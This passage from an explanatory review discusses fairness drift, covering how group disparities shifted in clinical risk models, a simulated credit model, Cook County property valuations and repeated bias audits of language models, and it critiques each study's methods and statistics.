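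| Accuracy | 7 points | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

Adjusting for demographic parity instead also brought the source gap almost to zero, but slightly increased the target gap, to 0.078. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly on fairness in the source data and still be unfair after a compound shift. These results come from one model and one correction method, so they do not show how often such harm occurs.

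### Clinical models over the years

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three random forest models on 2013 surgical records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1.74 million operations in total.

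The study compared the original models with versions that were updated whenever the predicted risks no longer matched overall outcomes. The updates recalibrated the risk scores but did not retrain the forests. The mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The process for triggering and choosing updates did not use race or sex.

| Accuracy gap | Without updates | With updates |
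|---|---|---|
| Readmission, women and men | Widened | Returned close to its initial size |
| Mortality, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Widened | No clear effect on the trend |
| Pneumonia, black and white patients | Widened | Still widened |

Accuracy here mostly reflects false alarms, because few patients had any of these complications. Only about 1% died, so the mortality model's accuracy depends almost entirely on the 99% who survived. The table is therefore little help in judging equal opportunity. The readmission model did not meet that criterion even at the start, when its true positive rate was 14 points lower for women than for men.

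A gap between groups can also narrow because performance worsens for the better-served group. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women but worsened for men, which narrowed the gap. The updates improved calibration more for men, leaving a larger gap than in the original model. Davis and colleagues suggest this happened because men accounted for about 91% of the operations and so dominated the updates.

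An update of this kind applies the same rule to everyone's score. If the cut-off stays fixed, this has much the same effect as moving the cut-off for all patients. If the groups have different distributions of scores, their error rates change by different amounts, so the gap between those rates can widen or narrow.

The study gives strong evidence that fairness can drift in a large health system and that model updates based on overall performance do not reliably correct the drift. The individual trends it reports are less certain, because Davis and colleagues tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests.

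In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) did retrain their models. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with a high risk of severe high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six chronological batches, with different patients in each, and compared four strategies. Each cell gives the equal-opportunity gap, then the demographic parity gap.

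| Groups defined by | No retraining | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| Age | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Caregiver's education | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Caregiver's income | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.18 |

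In every row, retraining on all past data gave smaller gaps than no retraining, and it raised the AUC from about 0.60 to 0.65. On average, retraining on only the latest batch gave the smallest gaps between girls and boys, and it did worse than no retraining only for age. These averages do not support the claim by Bilionis and colleagues that using only the latest batch consistently amplified disparities.

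Each dataset had only 99 to 181 patients, or roughly 17 to 30 per batch, and the averages are given without margins of error, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

Retraining can also affect groups unequally by changing predictions for the same person, which a comparison of acceptance rates would not detect. For 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, more than a fifth of predictions flipped between successive models.

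A hospital could instead aim an update at the patients for whom a model has become less accurate. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* tested this on a readmission model moved between hospitals. The paper's SHIFT method found a subgroup, made up of 42% of the target patients, for whom accuracy had dropped by 15.4%. An update based on this finding performed better on every measure in the comparison. However, SHIFT finds its subgroups from the data, so they may not match groups such as women and men.

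Hospitals also need to notice when a gap has changed. *KAISEN* (2026) presents an audit tool for clinical models and applies a running total that raises an alarm when small deviations in a fairness gap add up. The paper calls this an initial probe and notes that little work has applied such methods to clinical fairness.

### A credit model in a simulated recession

The evidence on credit is weaker because the borrowers appear to be artificial. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) used lending records dated 2015 to 2024, but describes the dataset as "built to mirror real economic and demographic changes", calls the study a "multi-year simulation" and leaves real banking data to future work. Unemployment rose from about 5% to over 15% during a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021, and the default rate rose from about 15% in 2015 to 23% in 2024.

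For each year, John trained a model on all earlier years and tested it on that year, so the classifier changed along with the data. The demographic parity gap between racial groups ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03, and the equal-opportunity gap from 0.01 to 0.08. The gaps changed most during the simulated recession. The paper shows the gaps for individual years only in plots.

John then recalibrated the model by group, using separate cut-offs to reduce disparities. The parity gap fell by 0.026 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.035. This is hard to reconcile with the range for race. A gap cannot shrink by more than its own size, so the racial gap would have to average at least 0.026, near the top of its range, and recalibration would have to remove almost all of it. The upper end of the interval, 0.035, is larger than any racial gap in the range. The average may include attributes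 with larger gaps, such as employment status, but the paper does not specify which attributes were averaged.

It is also unclear whether the new cut-offs made decisions less accurate. John reports that the AUC stayed the same, but new cut-offs cannot affect it because they leave the ranking of borrowers unchanged.

Even before recalibration, the model flagged very few borrowers as likely to default. Its F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most defaulters and raises few false alarms, was generally below 0.07 out of 1. At these default rates, a better-than-chance model scores that low only if it flags fewer than about 5% of borrowers. A lender that approves almost everyone will usually have a small parity gap, regardless of how good its model is.

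The study shows how group recalibration could work in a changing market. Its census data from 2014 to 2018 are real, but they record incomes, not loans, so the study can't show how much the method would help real borrowers.

### Property values in a moving market

A better-documented case comes from property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county's model sets property values rather than classifying, but its errors can still fall more heavily on one group. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) compared the county's valuations with sale prices, using 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022 for the main analysis. The county revalues each of three areas every three years and keeps the values fixed in between.

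Cheaper homes had higher valuations relative to their sale prices, so their owners paid too much tax. Liu measures this as the slope of the log ratio of valuation to price against log price, where zero is fair. In 2017 the slope in the southern suburbs was −0.46, so the ratio was about 4% lower for a home that cost 10% more. Prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighborhoods than in the most expensive ones. This drift alone made the 2017 valuations fairer while they were still in force, moving the slope closer to zero, at −0.38.

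The county introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared each area with others that had not yet received the new model. In Chicago, the new model reduced the slope by about half. In the southern suburbs, it had no detectable effect, partly because market changes had already reduced some of the unfairness. Price growth also stalled in 2023 in the neighborhoods where it had been fastest. The model had been trained on data from the boom, so its new valuations there were too high.

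An update based on recent drift can therefore be out of date when it takes effect. This evidence is stronger than a before-and-after comparison of one place because Liu had other areas for comparison. But the county changed its model, data and review rules together, so the results do not isolate the algorithm's effect. The Chicago estimate is also uncertain, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.08 in two versions of the main analysis.

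### Language models that change under the same name

When a company rents a model from a provider, the model can also change while the applicants stay the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited language models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. The models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders were fictional and differed only in their university and in names that signaled gender and origin.

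Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts again. Taken together, the nine measured effects of gender, origin and university had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the investment, and the advantage of French over white American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

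With only 36 names in the test, no single change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the overall pattern changed than that any one bias did. It also can't show whether OpenAI changed the model itself or only how the model was run, because the 2025 data don't record which version produced the responses.

Gaps between groups can change when a new model replaces an old one. When DeepSeek's 2026 model replaced its 2025 one, the gap in funding rates between elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on job applications and found that the earlier bias in favor of white applicants had reversed. Models from 2024 onward showed no gap or favored black applicants by up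 to 3 percentage points.

The wording and format of an audit can affect its results as much as the model does. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five models and found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. Anyone repeating an audit therefore needs to ask the same questions in the same way, as Facchini did.

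Methods that assume a frozen classifier fail when the provider updates the model. Suppose group B's prevalence stays at 0.20, but an update raises the group's acceptance rate from 0.32 to 0.38. A lender that still used the old error rates would estimate prevalence as (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.30 and wrongly conclude that more applicants would repay.

The lender could detect such a change by regularly sending the model the same set of old applications with known outcomes. Apart from random variation, any difference in the answers would come from the model, and the lender could calculate the new error rates by comparing the answers with the known outcomes. Facchini recommends that providers identify the model version in every response and that auditors repeat their tests whenever the model changes.
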